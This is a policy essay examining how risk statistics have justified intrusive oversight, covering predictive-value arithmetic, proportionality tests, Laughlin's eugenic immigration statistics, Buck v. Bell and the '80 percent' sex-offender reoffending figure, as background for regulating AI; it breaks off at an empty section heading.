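# Risk Numbers as Grounds for Intrusive Oversight: Historical Cases and Lessons for AI

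## What a risk number must show to justify intrusion

Governments often defend intrusive oversight with a risk number. Intrusive oversight is monitoring, search, inspection or restriction that the person or organization subject to it cannot freely refuse. A risk number is the probability, frequency or size of a harm, or a figure that stands in for one. Seven cases show how such numbers have worked: eugenic sterilization and immigration quotas in the United States, sex-offender registries, polygraph screening of government employees, the National Security Agency's collection of telephone records, welfare-fraud scoring in the Netherlands, inspection of nuclear power plants, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear material. Governments now face a similar choice about how much monitoring of AI developers and users the available measurements of AI risk can support.

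The argument has the same outline each time. The risk is X, an official says, and therefore the state may intrude. X may be a percentage, a count of plots or a probability per year. The "therefore" covers four separate questions:

1. Where did the number come from? Somebody counted, sampled, modelled or guessed, and may have had a stake in the answer.
2. Does it measure the harm, or something easier to count?
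3. Would the intrusion reduce that harm, and by how much?
4. Is the reduction worth the intrusion, including its cost to people who pose no danger?

The same four questions apply to each of the seven cases and then to AI. Answering one question well does not answer the others. For example, a health ministry may know how many people a disease killed last winter without knowing whether closing schools would have saved any of them.

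### What a flag is worth

Many of these programs rely on a test, such as a questionnaire, a polygraph or an algorithm, that flags some people. The base rate is the share of the examined population that has the property the authority is looking for. If 10 of 1,000 people have it, the base rate is 1%. Sensitivity is the share of people with the property whom the test flags. The false positive rate is the share of people without the property whom it flags.

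Suppose the test has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. It flags 9 of the 10 true cases and about 50 of the other 990 people. An official holding that list of 59 names wants to know the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged cases that are true cases. Nine in 59 is about 15%. Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for reversing a conditional probability, gives the answer for any inputs:

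Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (false positive rate × (1 − base rate))]

With the figures above this is 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.0495), or 0.154.

A test's predictive value depends mostly on the base rate. In a population where one person in ten is a true case, the same test has a predictive value of 67%. Where one in a thousand is, the value falls below 2%. Better sensitivity hardly helps, since a test that caught all ten true cases in the original example would still have a predictive value of only 17%. To make a flag as likely right as wrong, the designer would have to cut the false positive rate from 5% to about 0.9%. The seller of the original test could truthfully advertise that it classifies 95% of people correctly, even though a test that flagged nobody would classify 99% correctly. The same arithmetic applies to the 10,000 employees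 in the polygraph case.

European airline screening produces results close to those in the invented example. The EU's Passenger Name Record Directive requires airlines to send booking data to national police units, which automatically compare it with databases and pre-written profiles. In its 2022 judgment *Ligue des droits humains*, the Court of Justice of the European Union noted that in 2018 and 2019, human reviewers checking matches individually found that at least five out of six of the people identified had been wrongly matched. The predictive value was therefore at most 17%, and would be lower if some of the people still flagged after review were harmless.

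Christian Thönnes and Niovi Vavoula, in Verfassungsblog's *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (2023), argued that such a result was almost mathematically certain, because the system looks for a handful of terrorists and serious offenders among hundreds of millions of flight passengers a year. Their "false positive rate" appears to mean the share of flags that prove wrong. The false positive rate as defined above, the share of harmless passengers flagged, could be far below 1% even if five flags in six were wrong, so it helps to check which denominator a source uses.

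How low a predictive value is tolerable depends on what a flag leads to. If an officer only takes a second look at a passenger's booking, five wrong flags in six may be acceptable. If someone loses a job or their liberty, the same figure is much harder to justify. The choice of threshold, the value of the measure at which a consequence follows, matters for the same reason, because a lower threshold catches more of the true cases but also flags more innocent people. Officials may prefer a lower threshold. *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI* (Janjeva, Calder and Oswald, 2023) cites earlier research in which intelligence analysts regarded a missed threat as the most serious error and tolerated more false alarms under time pressure. It adds that too many false alarms can divert investigators from the real culprits. Even an agency that cares only about catching people therefore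 has a reason to limit false alarms.

### Validity, calibration and digits

All of this assumes that somebody can tell which cases are true ones. Often nobody can, so the people who build the test use a substitute. This can reduce the number's validity, which is the degree to which it measures what it is said to measure. Arrests, for instance, are a convenient substitute for crimes, but they also depend on where the police patrol and which victims come forward.

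A risk tool is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of all the people to whom it assigns a 20% chance of reoffending, about 20% should go on to reoffend. A calibrated tool can still lack validity, because its probabilities may match how often people are arrested but not how often they commit crimes. It can also be of little use. A tool that assigned everybody the base rate would be perfectly calibrated, but an official couldn't use it to decide whom to watch.

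Checking a risk number's calibration requires many observed outcomes, but the gravest harms are rare. *States' Prevention of Terrorism and the Rule of Law* (2022), an essay from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, makes this point about crime prediction. Police forces mostly predict burglaries because burglaries are common, whereas terrorist acts are rare and tend to differ from one another. Some of the essay's remarks about the limits of AI are probably outdated, but the shortage of outcomes would still hamper any forecaster, human or machine, because it comes from the rarity of the events.

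A risk number can be precise even when there is little evidence that it is accurate. Precision here means how finely a number is stated, and accuracy means how close it is to the truth. The predictive value in the example above is 15.3846% to four decimal places. But if the designers knew only that the false positive rate was between 2% and 10%, the predictive value could be anything from 31% down to 8%. Even the first digit of 15.3846% would then be in doubt, and the decimals, which come from the division, carry no information about the test.

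Janjeva and colleagues interviewed 14 British officials and lawyers about surveillance. Some of them feared that a mathematical score for intrusion would create "false confidence", particularly in the middling cases where the details matter most. That worry seems right to me about overly precise scores for either intrusion or risk, though a rough number with an honest range is still better than an adjective.

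[Correction: the last sentence above is garbled and should read: "The worry applies to over-precise scores of either kind, though a rough number with an honest range is still better than an adjective."]

### Groups, individuals, facilities and programs

Risk numbers also differ in what they are about, and a number that supports one kind of measure may give no support to another.

A number about a group can support a rule that treats all its members alike, or a decision about where to send resources, but it only weakly supports singling out one member. The UK Supreme Court decided *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013) on this point. The Treasury had barred the British financial sector from dealing with one Iranian bank because of its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear program. Five of the nine justices found that the risk was inherent in banking and no greater at this bank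 than at comparable ones, and that singling it out was therefore arbitrary. The other four thought the Treasury had good reasons for its choice.

A risk number about an individual needs the closest checking because it can support measures against that person. In 2017, Germany's federal police introduced RADAR-iTE, a tool for assessing the risk that particular people will commit Islamist attacks. According to ICCT, the authorities can use measures including wiretapping, electronic monitoring and preventive detention against people in the high-risk category. An individual's score is often a statistic about a group, based on how similar people behaved in the past. That may be good evidence, but it differs from evidence of something the person has done.

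A risk number for a facility, such as the yearly probability of an accident at a nuclear plant, can support inspecting the plant and setting conditions on its operator, but it gives no grounds for suspecting anyone who works there.

A measure of a program's success, such as a count of plots stopped or frauds found, can help decide whether to keep the program. It needs to be compared with what would have happened without the program, since the police might have found the same people by ordinary means. Even with that comparison, it cannot show that the next person on the program's list is dangerous.

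### The four steps of proportionality

Courts in Europe and elsewhere have a standard way of asking whether an intrusion is justified. Proportionality is the legal test of whether a measure has a legitimate aim, serves it, is necessary and is worth its intrusion. UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) traces the European versions to German administrative law and the British one largely to a Canadian judgment of 1986, *R v Oakes*. The UK Supreme Court's *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025), a challenge to sanctions over Russia's invasion of Ukraine, restates the four steps:

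1. Is the aim important enough to justify interfering with a fundamental right?
2. Is there a rational connection between the measure and the aim?
3. Would a less intrusive measure have achieved the aim?
4. Does the measure strike a fair balance between the individual's rights and the community's interests?

Most of the seven cases are American, and American courts use other tests. This report uses the steps to assess all the cases, although the law did not require the American governments to follow them.

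A number for the size of a harm is evidence for step one, the legitimacy of the aim, where governments seldom need it. Nobody in *Shvidler* disputed that the aim was legitimate, and the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that fighting terrorism and serious crime could justify even serious interference with privacy.

Step two requires only limited evidence about the measure. Lord Reed's judgment in *Bank Mellat*, as UK Human Rights Blog explains it, requires only that the measure logically further the aim. A large enough harm can again reduce what is required. Blackstone Chambers, a set of London barristers, notes that the majority in *Shvidler* would accept a less direct connection where the public interest is very important. In the passenger-data judgment, the European court held that wrong matches limited the system's suitability but did not make it unsuitable, because the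 system had already identified some passengers who presented a risk and because human reviewers checked the matches. Verfassungsblog points out that the court never said how many wrong matches would be too many.

Step three requires a comparison between measures, which an estimate of the harm cannot provide. Janjeva and colleagues found that practitioners sometimes use "necessity" to mean a pressing social need, which is step one, and sometimes to mean the absence of a less intrusive means, which is step three. An official who proves that a danger is grave has shown necessity only in the first sense. Judges are cautious at step three too, since almost anyone can think of a slightly milder alternative if they ignore cost and practicality.

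The size of the harm matters again at step four, but only the part the measure would prevent counts. Lord Reed's formula includes the importance of the aim only "to the extent that the measure will contribute to its achievement". If a harm kills 200 people a year and a surveillance program would prevent two of those deaths, only those two belong in the balance. Quoting the 200 overstates the benefit a hundredfold. Janjeva and colleagues observe that extra surveillance eventually brings smaller and smaller reductions in harm, so the benefit to be counted for each expansion of a program also shrinks.

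In *Bridges* (2020), a challenge to live facial recognition by South Wales Police, the English Court of Appeal held that a negligible effect on one person's privacy gains no weight in the balance because many others experienced it too: "It is not a question of simple multiplication." Critics reply that scanning whole crowds puts a population under surveillance, which an individual claim cannot capture. The ruling makes sense for a claimant who complains only of the effect on himself, but it is a poor guide for a legislature deciding whether to have the program at all. The security benefit is a total over the whole population, so the harms should be totalled in the same way.

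Judges may also do little to examine the number itself. In *Shvidler*, the majority of the UK Supreme Court gave ministers a wide margin of judgment on national security and foreign policy, partly because governments have experts and secret information that courts lack. The court assessed the effects on the claimants for itself. This division of labour is reasonable, but it means a risk estimate can pass all four steps without anyone outside the government checking where it came from or whether it measures the harm.

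## Eugenic statistics, immigration quotas and sterilization in the United States

Eugenics was a movement to improve the human population by controlling who had children. Its American followers wanted to keep out immigrants they considered hereditarily inferior and to sterilize people they considered unfit to be parents. Harry Laughlin worked for both aims at the Eugenics Record Office, a research centre at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, that collected family histories. He gave Congress statistics about immigrants and gave a Virginia court an opinion about a young woman named Carrie Buck.

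### Laughlin's quota fulfillment

Mezzano (2009), in *Not the race of Dante*, a history of the campaign against southern Italian immigration, describes how Laughlin became a congressional expert. After Laughlin testified in 1920, Albert Johnson, chairman of the House Committee on Immigration and Naturalization, appointed him the committee's "expert eugenics agent". Johnson and two colleagues asked him to study "degeneracy" among immigrants. Laughlin reported at a hearing on 21 November 1922, which the government printed as *Analysis of America's Modern Melting Pot* (1923). Before Laughlin explained his method, Johnson told the committee that the data were "biologically and statistically thorough, and apparently sound".

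Laughlin had asked state and federal institutions for the birthplace or race of each inmate and for the diagnosis or reason for confinement. The institutions included prisons, mental hospitals and homes for the "feeble-minded", the period's term for people with intellectual disabilities. For each group and each condition he then worked out a "quota fulfillment":

Number expected = all inmates with the condition × the group's share of the US population

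Quota fulfillment = (number found ÷ number expected) × 100

A congressman asked how the method had worked out for insanity among Italians, and Laughlin went through the figures. The 1910 census had counted 1,343,125 people of Italian birth, or 1.46% of the population. The 93 hospitals in the survey held 84,106 inmates, so he expected 1.46% of them, or 1,228, to be Italian-born. He found 1,938 and gave the quota fulfillment as 157.53%. The counts give 157.8%. Laughlin's figure was wrong after the decimal point because he had divided two rounded percentages, the Italian-born share of inmates (2.30%) by the Italian-born share of the population (1.46%).

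That slip hardly matters, and the survey was probably better than the guesswork and small samples that Laughlin said he was replacing. The greater problem was his interpretation of the ratio, which he called a measure of the "relative soundness" of immigrant stocks and of the inborn quality of future generations. By the end of the hearing, as Mezzano records, he was telling the committee that the handicaps he had counted were "inherent in the blood". But he had counted people in institutions on one day and had collected no data that could separate heredity from poverty, illness, migration or the lack of a family to go home to.

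### Who ends up in a public institution

The ratio was therefore valid only if every group sent its sick and disabled members to public institutions at the same rate. Laughlin's own definition gave reason to doubt this. He defined a "socially inadequate" person as one whom society had to support, whether in an institution, through outside charity or at home with relatives, but his survey could find only those in institutions. An immigrant who had come alone and fell ill had no relatives nearby to take him in.

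Feeble-mindedness had a further problem, because the hearing record defines it as an inborn inability to cope "without custodial assistance". Laughlin counted people in custody, so custody was part of both the definition and the count. A family's ability to look after a disabled child would affect both.

At the committee's next hearings, in the winter of 1923–24, a witness named Rufus Lutz objected to Laughlin's choice of institutions. Laughlin had left out private ones, where richer and longer-settled families could place their relatives. Mezzano quotes Lutz's view that this mistake "affects the accuracy of every quota fulfillment figure in the report". Johnson cited a lack of time, and another committee member, John Box of Texas, attacked Lutz's credibility.

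Age could distort the ratio too. Mental hospitals mostly hold adults, but Laughlin compared immigrants with the whole population, including its children. Senator William Dillingham, an earlier sponsor of quotas, had described the newer immigrants as mostly young single men. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all Americans and nine in ten immigrants were adults. Suppose also that 4 in every 1,000 adults were in a mental hospital, whatever their origin, and that no children were. The hospitals would then hold 2 in every 1,000 of the whole population but 3.6 in every 1,000 immigrants. Laughlin's formula would give the immigrants a quota fulfillment of 180%, even though an adult immigrant was no more likely to be in a mental hospital than any other adult. Comparing adult immigrants with other adults of the same age and sex would have removed this effect.

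The census year mattered less, at least for Italians. Laughlin divided inmates counted in January 1921 by a population counted in 1910, and the southern and eastern European share of the population grew between those dates. The Migration Policy Institute puts their share of the foreign-born at 16% in 1900 and 41% in 1920. If the Italian-born share of the whole population had grown by a tenth after 1910, from 1.46% to about 1.61%, the quota fulfillment would fall from 158% to about 143%. This correction is noticeable, but it would still leave an excess that the problems raised in the other objections might explain.

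Laughlin's results didn't rank immigrants in the order that restrictionists wanted. He told the committee that the foreign-born as a whole had an incidence of insanity in public hospitals 2.85 times that of the general population. Italians, at about 1.6 times, were well below the average for immigrants. He also concluded that immigration was not bringing much blindness into the country. Madison Grant, a prominent writer on "Nordic" superiority, complained to Johnson that the survey put the Irish in a very bad light. A reader could rank the nationalities in several ways from these tables, depending on which condition seemed most important.

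### Jennings's recalculation

Restrictionists wanted the figures to support basing immigration quotas on an older census. The emergency law of 1921 had limited each European nationality's yearly immigration to 3% of its members counted in the United States in 1910. Johnson and his allies proposed using the 1890 census instead, which was taken before most southern and eastern Europeans had arrived. According to the historian Mae Ngai's article *The Architecture of Race in American Immigration Law*, this would cut southern and eastern Europe's share of the quotas from 45% to 15%.

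Herbert Spencer Jennings, a zoologist at Johns Hopkins University, criticized Laughlin's evidence in the magazine *The Survey* in December 1923 and testified briefly the next month. Mezzano calls him the only professional biologist to contest Laughlin's testimony. Jennings had no particular sympathy for Italians, and as a student in Naples in 1897 he had written home about the "worthless, dirty, indecent" people he saw there.

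Jennings asked the committee to consider how basing the quotas on the 1890 census instead of the 1910 census would change the number of "defectives" admitted. He calculated that the country would receive fewer criminals, feeble-minded people and people with tuberculosis, but more people who were insane, epileptic or dependent on public support. These changes would roughly cancel out, leaving the total "practically the same".

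This was more damaging than any objection to the survey's accuracy, because even if Laughlin was right about how often each nationality entered institutions, and even about heredity, the law would still fail to reduce the harm that was supposed to justify it. In terms of proportionality, the policy had no rational connection with its stated aim, though it was very effective at reducing the admission of Italians, Poles and Jews. Jennings added that the underlying statistics were uncertain. Biased institutional counts would bias his totals too, but his result did show that the advocates' evidence could not support their conclusion.

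Laughlin replied in March 1924 that nobody should take seriously a critic who had done no field studies. He also claimed that Jennings had reached the same main conclusion as he had, which Mezzano calls a gross distortion. The demand for field work was also irrelevant, because anyone with the tables and two censuses could check whether a new quota base would change the total. Joseph Gillman's *Statistics and the Immigration Problem*, published that year, also attacked restrictionist statistics.

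### The Army intelligence tests

The second set of numbers came from the First World War, when psychologists led by Robert Yerkes tested Army recruits. They gave the Alpha test to men who could read English and the Beta test, which used pictures and symbols, to those who couldn't. Carl Brigham, a psychologist at Princeton, analysed the scores by country of birth in *A Study of American Intelligence* (1923). He concluded that recent immigrants were less intelligent than earlier ones and that "Nordic" Europeans were superior to "Alpine" and "Mediterranean" Europeans.

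Brigham had found that foreign-born recruits who had lived longer in the United States scored better. Years of hearing English, attending American schools and learning how such tests work could explain the difference. Brigham preferred the explanation that each wave of immigrants had been innately less able than the last. He could not tell from the scores which explanation was right, because in a single round of testing, the recruits who had lived in the country longer were also those who had arrived earlier. He would have needed to retest the same people some years later, or to test immigrants from different periods as they arrived.

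Laughlin was using the Army results before Brigham's book came out. Mezzano recounts that in his 1922 testimony, Laughlin dismissed the existing literacy requirement for immigrants as a test of opportunity and proposed intelligence tests at immigration stations, on the grounds that they measured something inborn. He suggested setting the cutoff for exclusion between "low average (C-)" and "inferior (D)". His objection to the literacy requirement applied equally to the intelligence tests, which also rewarded schooling and familiarity with American life. He argued again in his 1924 testimony, *Europe as an emigrant exporting continent*, that "natural intelligence" should be a factor in selecting immigrants.

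Critics objected quickly. Lutz told the House committee that a third of those who took the Beta test were Italian, although Italians made up only 14% of the immigrant population. That would distort any comparison that treated the Beta group as representative of immigrants. Aleš Hrdlička, an anthropologist at the Smithsonian Institution, wrote in November 1923 that Brigham's work was "imperfect and already rather discredited". He asked to leave an advisory committee on "selective immigration" whose draft report relied on it. Grant chaired the advisory committee, Laughlin was its secretary and Johnson was a member, so the head of the congressional inquiry (Johnson) and his expert (Laughlin) both belonged to a group campaigning for a particular result.

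Brigham withdrew his conclusions in a 1930 article, *Intelligence Tests of Immigrant Groups*. He argued that psychologists could not combine the scores from the different parts of the Army tests into one measure of intelligence, and that a test in English could fairly compare only people with equal opportunity to learn the language. He wrote that his own study was without foundation. The retraction was unusually frank, but by then the immigration law had been in force for six years.

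### From the tables to the Immigration Act

Laughlin wanted more than quotas, and in his 1924 testimony he asked Congress to require pedigree examinations in the emigrants' home countries, with field workers gathering each applicant's family history. Prescott Hall of the Immigration Restriction League, a lobbying group, had already told the Record Office's director, Charles Davenport, that such a scheme would never work. Hall argued that there were too many immigrants, that American agents abroad would be open to bribery, and that it would be easier to exclude large numbers of southeastern Europeans. Family histories would have been poor evidence about an applicant, but they would at least have concerned that applicant's family, whereas a nationality quota took no account of the individual.

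Members of the House challenged the numbers during floor debate in April 1924. Emanuel Celler of New York said that Laughlin's testimony was full of deliberate falsehoods and that Johnson had privately admitted inaccuracies in it. Adolph Sabath of Illinois called the racial theory behind the bill pseudoscience. William Vaile of Colorado, one of the members who had requested Laughlin's study, claimed that recent Polish immigrants outnumbered the native stock in Buffalo by 20,000. When a New York member challenged him, Vaile asked whether the member disagreed with the census. Mezzano checked the census and found nothing to support the claim. The 1920 returns for Buffalo list 83,344 Polish speakers and 380,512 native-born residents.

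None of this changed the outcome. The House first passed its bill 323 to 71. The final version passed 308 to 62 in the House and 69 to 9 in the Senate, and President Coolidge signed it on 26 May 1924. The act set each nationality's quota at 2% of its members in the 1890 census. A new system based on the "national origins" of the whole American population was to replace these quotas in 1927. Restrictionists proposed to reconstruct those origins from the 1790 census, which had not recorded where people or their ancestors came from.

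The Spectator (1925) reported that total yearly quotas immediately fell from 357,803 to under 170,000. The British and Irish quota fell by only about a fifth, from 77,342 to 62,574, while the quotas for Russia, Poland and Italy became negligible.

Scholars disagree about how much the intelligence tests influenced Congress. Stephen Jay Gould argued in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981) that they played a large part. Mark Snyderman and Richard Herrnstein replied in *Intelligence Tests and the Immigration Act of 1924* (1983) that the tests hardly came up in the congressional debates, that the Act did not mention them, and that most psychologists in the field had not used them to campaign for restriction.

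The documents in Mezzano's history support a position between the two. Test results reached the people who wrote the law. Laughlin presented them at a hearing, Grant cited the poor Irish scores in a letter to Johnson, and the draft report of the selective immigration committee relied on both Yerkes and Brigham. The lack of House floor speeches about psychology therefore doesn't show that the tests had no influence. But the restrictionists seem to have chosen the policy first. Richards Bradley of the Immigration Restriction League wrote to Johnson in March 1924 that he had no strong preference between the 1890 and 1910 censuses, as long as the percentage stayed low. Johnson joked in the House that he didn't care whether immigrants were "round heads, longheads, or bone heads", since Congress was going to cut their numbers anyway.

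The same is probably true of Laughlin's ratios. Mezzano argues that Laughlin prevailed partly because he sounded certain, while Jennings, a careful scientist, expressed doubt. That may be true, but Johnson had also secured ten restrictionist votes on a committee of seventeen, and he gave Jennings very little time to speak. The 1924 majorities were so large that Congress would very likely have passed a similar law without any table of inmates. The statistics let members describe a preference for some nationalities over others as a scientific finding, which made the law easier to defend.

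### Buck v. Bell

In 1924, Virginia passed a law, based in part on a model statute by Laughlin, that allowed state institutions to sterilize inmates they judged to have hereditary defects. For a test case, the state's Colony for Epileptics and Feebleminded chose Carrie Buck, a young woman who had recently had a baby and whose mother was already an inmate.

The state now needed evidence about one person, so it did not use the quota fulfillments. It had mental-age scores for Buck and her mother, and a social worker's impression that there was something not quite normal about Buck's baby. Laughlin stated in a written deposition that Buck's feeble-mindedness was hereditary. He had never met or examined her, and relied on information from the colony's superintendent, who wanted to sterilize her. His opinion therefore gave the court no independent check on the colony's claims.

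In 1927 the Supreme Court upheld the law with one dissent. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that a state that could compel vaccination could also compel sterilization, and wrote, "Three generations of imbeciles are enough." Buck's daughter, the supposed third generation, later made the honor roll at her school.

Holmes's comparison assumed that sterilization would reduce feeble-mindedness much as vaccination reduces smallpox. The eugenicists' own theory gave little ground for this. Davenport taught that typical feeble-mindedness appeared when a child inherited the same defect from both parents, which makes it what geneticists call a recessive trait. Laughlin's hearing record contains an estimate that half of 1% of Americans were feeble-minded. Suppose that both claims were correct and that people chose partners without regard to the trait. If q is the share of defective copies among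 all copies of the gene, then:

Share of people affected = q² = 0.005, so q ≈ 0.071

Share who are healthy carriers = 2q(1 − q) ≈ 0.13

If the state sterilized every affected person before they had children, q in the next generation would be q ÷ (1 + q), or about 0.066. The share of people affected would fall from 0.50% to 0.44%. About 93% of the defective copies would be in healthy carriers, whom no institution could identify. Halving the share affected would take about six generations. The geneticist Reginald Punnett had published a similar calculation in 1917, ten years before the judgment. Intellectual disability in fact has many causes, so the real effect of sterilizing people like Carrie Buck was unknown, and neither Virginia nor Laughlin had measured it.

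American states sterilized tens of thousands of people under eugenic laws, many of them after the Court had given its approval.

### How long correction took

Jennings published his criticism about 13 months after Laughlin's testimony and five months before the Immigration Act became law. The Carnegie Institution of Washington, which paid for Laughlin's work and was the Record Office's main funder, took until 1935 to send a committee of scientists to examine the office's files. The committee found the records unsatisfactory for the study of human genetics. Field workers had filled them with judgments of character that an outsider could seldom make reliably. Laughlin had been open about this method. Mezzano notes that in his 1924 testimony, Laughlin listed truthfulness, altruism, religious feeling and artistic sense among the traits that investigators could establish by studying families in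 the field.

The Record Office stayed open until the end of 1939. Congress abolished the national-origins quotas in 1965. Emanuel Celler, who sponsored that law in the House, had denounced Laughlin's testimony there in 1924. The Supreme Court has never expressly overruled *Buck v. Bell*.

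## The 80 percent reoffending figure and sex-offender registries

A sex-offender registry is a government list of people convicted of sexual offences, who must keep the authorities informed of where they live and work. Registries spread quickly in the United States after 1994, when a neighbour with earlier convictions for sex offences against children murdered Megan Kanka, a seven-year-old girl in New Jersey. By 1996 every state had a version of "Megan's Law", which combines registration with public notice. Some states and towns also restrict where registrants may live, or bar them from parks and public libraries.

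Supporters defended these laws by claiming that sex offenders reoffend very often. The best-known figure behind that claim was an 80% reoffending rate for untreated offenders. Like Laughlin's opinion of Carrie Buck, it reached the Supreme Court untested.

### From a magazine to the Supreme Court

Ellman and Ellman (2015), in *Frightening and High*, traced the figure to a 1986 article in *Psychology Today*, a magazine for general readers. The article cited no study for its claim that most untreated sex offenders reoffend after leaving prison: "indeed, as many as 80% do." Its lead author, Robert Freeman-Longo, was a counsellor who ran a treatment program for imprisoned sex offenders in Oregon. He contrasted the 80% with a lower rate, also unsupported, for men who completed his program.

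Two years later the National Institute of Corrections, part of the Justice Department, published a manual for prison staff. In its preface, Schwartz (1988), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Treating the Incarcerated Male Sex Offender*, put the rate for treated offenders at around 15% and credited Freeman-Longo by name for a rate of around 80% among the untreated. The preface allowed that both figures might be exaggerated. A later chapter of the same manual listed four follow-up studies of untreated offenders, with these rates of new sex crimes:

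| Group | Number of people | Years followed | New sex crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 2,934 | 12–24 | 10% |
| England | 174 | 13–23 | 37% |
| New York | 141 | 5 | 14.4% |
| Connecticut | 122 | 0–3 | 15.5% |

All of these rates are less than half the 80% figure. The chapter also warned that direct comparisons of treated and untreated groups were "very misleading", partly because people who volunteer for treatment may differ from those who don't.

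Ellman and Ellman think the Supreme Court probably learned of the manual from a brief by the Solicitor General, the federal government's lawyer before the Court. The case, *McKune v. Lile* (2002), was about a prison treatment program in Kansas. Robert Lile, a prisoner convicted of rape, refused to list his past sexual acts on a form because prosecutors could have used the answers against him. Officials told him he would lose privileges and move to a maximum-security unit. The Court ruled five to four for the prison.

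Justice Anthony Kennedy's opinion for four of the five justices (reproduced on FindLaw) put the reoffending rate of untreated offenders at "as high as 80%" and referred to "a frightening and high risk of recidivism". Kennedy kept the manual's caution about exaggeration but left out Freeman-Longo's name, so readers could not tell that the estimate came from one man who ran a treatment program. The contrast between 80% for untreated offenders and 15% for treated ones greatly overstated what treatment achieves. A later Justice Department review, Przybylski's *Effectiveness of Treatment for Adult Sex Offenders*, concluded that treatment can reduce sexual reoffending over five years by 5–8 percent.

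The following year Kennedy used the phrase again in *Smith v. Doe* (2003), this time writing for a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court. Alaska law required people with one conviction for a less serious sex offence to confirm their details every year for 15 years. People with an aggravated offence, or with two or more offences, had to do so four times a year for life. The state published their names, photographs, addresses and employers online. Two men who had left prison in 1990, before the law existed, argued that applying it to them was retroactive punishment, which the Constitution forbids.

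The Court held that registration was a civil safety measure. Kennedy cited *McKune* in writing that the risk of reoffending was "frightening and high", and he wrote that Alaska could judge sex offenders as a class without assessing each person. Justice David Souter agreed with the result but thought the law probably covered many people who posed no real threat. According to Ellman and Ellman, neither of the two men had reoffended in the twelve years since his release, and a court had found one of them rehabilitated and returned his daughter to his custody.

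Kennedy justified the length of the reporting duty by citing a 1997 Justice Department report on child molesters, some of whom had reoffended as late as 20 years after release. The sample had only 115 child molesters, all from a Massachusetts centre for people the state considered sexually dangerous. In its summary of the report, the Office of Justice Programs warned that officials had been making critical decisions about dangerousness without "a sound knowledge base".

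By 2015, Ellman and Ellman had found the phrase "frightening and high" in 91 judicial opinions and in briefs in 101 cases. The Iowa Supreme Court credited the claim to "numerous authorities" but cited only *Smith*. In Kansas, a corrections psychologist judged that a 25-year-old man convicted for having intercourse with a 15-year-old girl was at low risk of reoffending. The Kansas Supreme Court still upheld his lifetime supervision, citing the high risk attributed to sex offenders in general in *Smith*.

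The Court might well have decided *Smith* the same way without the phrase. It required only that the law be a reasonable means to public safety, and it also cited better evidence that released sex offenders were much more likely than other released prisoners to be arrested for a new sex crime. The phrase probably did more harm in cases like the Kansas one, where a court had evidence about the individual but gave more weight to a claim about sex offenders as a class.

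### Event, period and group

A reoffending rate depends on which event counts, over what period and for which group. The same people can have several accurate rates, depending on the event chosen. In the Bureau of Justice Statistics report *Recidivism of Sex Offenders Released from State Prison*, Alper and Durose (2019) tracked people who left prison in 30 US states in 2005 after serving time for rape or sexual assault. Over the next nine years, police arrested 8% of them for another rape or sexual assault and 67% for a crime of any kind. Half had a new arrest that led to a conviction, compared with 69% of all released prisoners.

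Returns to prison are an even less suitable measure. Ellman and Ellman report that 92% of the registrants California sent back to prison had broken parole rules, which can forbid things as minor as going to a bar. Fewer than 1% had committed a new sex offence.

The 2005 data support the comparison the Court made in *Smith*. Released sex offenders were more than three times as likely as other released prisoners to be arrested for rape or sexual assault. But they made up 5% of the people released and 16% of the later arrests for those crimes. Even a registry that stopped all of them from reoffending would not have prevented the crimes behind the other 84% of arrests, or any sex crimes by people who had not been in prison.

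Reoffending rates depend on the follow-up period and the group measured. *High-Risk Sex Offenders May Not Be High Risk Forever* (Hanson, Harris and colleagues, 2014) combined 21 samples, most from outside the United States, covering 7,740 offenders, and grouped the men by their scores on Static-99R, a checklist of risk factors. Of the high-risk group, about a quarter of the total, 22% reoffended sexually within five years. Ellman and Ellman give the other rates from the study: 32% of the high-risk group within 15 years, 6.7% of the moderate-risk group within five years, and about 2% of the low-risk group within five years and 5% within 15. Depending on the underlying study, a new offence meant a new charge or a new conviction.

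The risk falls with each year that a person stays free of new sexual offences. For high-risk men who had gone ten years without one, the rate over the next five years was 4.2%. As a rule of thumb, the expected risk for men halves with every five offence-free years, according to *The Sexual Recidivism Rates of Women Are Still Low*, a meta-analysis that summarizes the earlier research on men. If 20% of a group reoffend in the first five years, 10% of the rest do so in the next five and 5% of those remaining in the five after that, the total is:

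1 − (0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.316

That is close to the recorded 32%. Continuing the halving indefinitely gives a lifetime total of about 35%.

Some of this fall is a sorting effect, because the most dangerous men reoffend early and leave the group. In *Reductions in risk based on time offense free in the community* (2017), Hanson, Harris and colleagues point out that the difference between sorting and personal change doesn't matter for a registry, since the people who remain are less dangerous either way. They found that after 10 to 15 years, most men with a sexual offence were no more likely to commit a later sexual offence than men with records only for other crimes. The rate among the latter was 1–2% over five years.

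There is less evidence for the longest offence-free periods. In the 2014 study, 61 high-risk men had gone 17 years without a new sexual offence, and researchers followed them for at least five more years. None reoffended, but a true five-year rate of almost 5% could produce no cases among 61 people.

Newer samples mostly have lower rates. In *Long Term Recidivism Rates Among Individuals at High Risk to Sexually Reoffend*, Hanson, Lee and Thornton (2022) cite an average of 4.2% across 13 studies published between 2013 and 2021, covering 48,025 people. They deliberately chose a very high-risk group for their own study. From a sample of Canadian men, half of whom had already reoffended while under supervision, they selected 99 with very high risk scores and many other risk factors. Over 20 years, 52% of these men committed a new sexual offence and 74% committed a violent offence of some kind.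 A figure near 80% can therefore be roughly right for a very dangerous group over a long period, if reoffending is defined broadly.

An official label of dangerousness doesn't guarantee that somebody belongs to a group with a high reoffending rate. *Assessing the Real Risk of Sexually Violent Predators* (Lave and Zimring, 2018) describes a California study of people whom the state had held in a locked facility as "sexually violent predators". Only 6.5% of those who had gone untreated were arrested for a new sex crime within 4.8 years of release. Internal memos and emails show that the state mental health department tried to suppress the study.

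### Offences that never lead to an arrest

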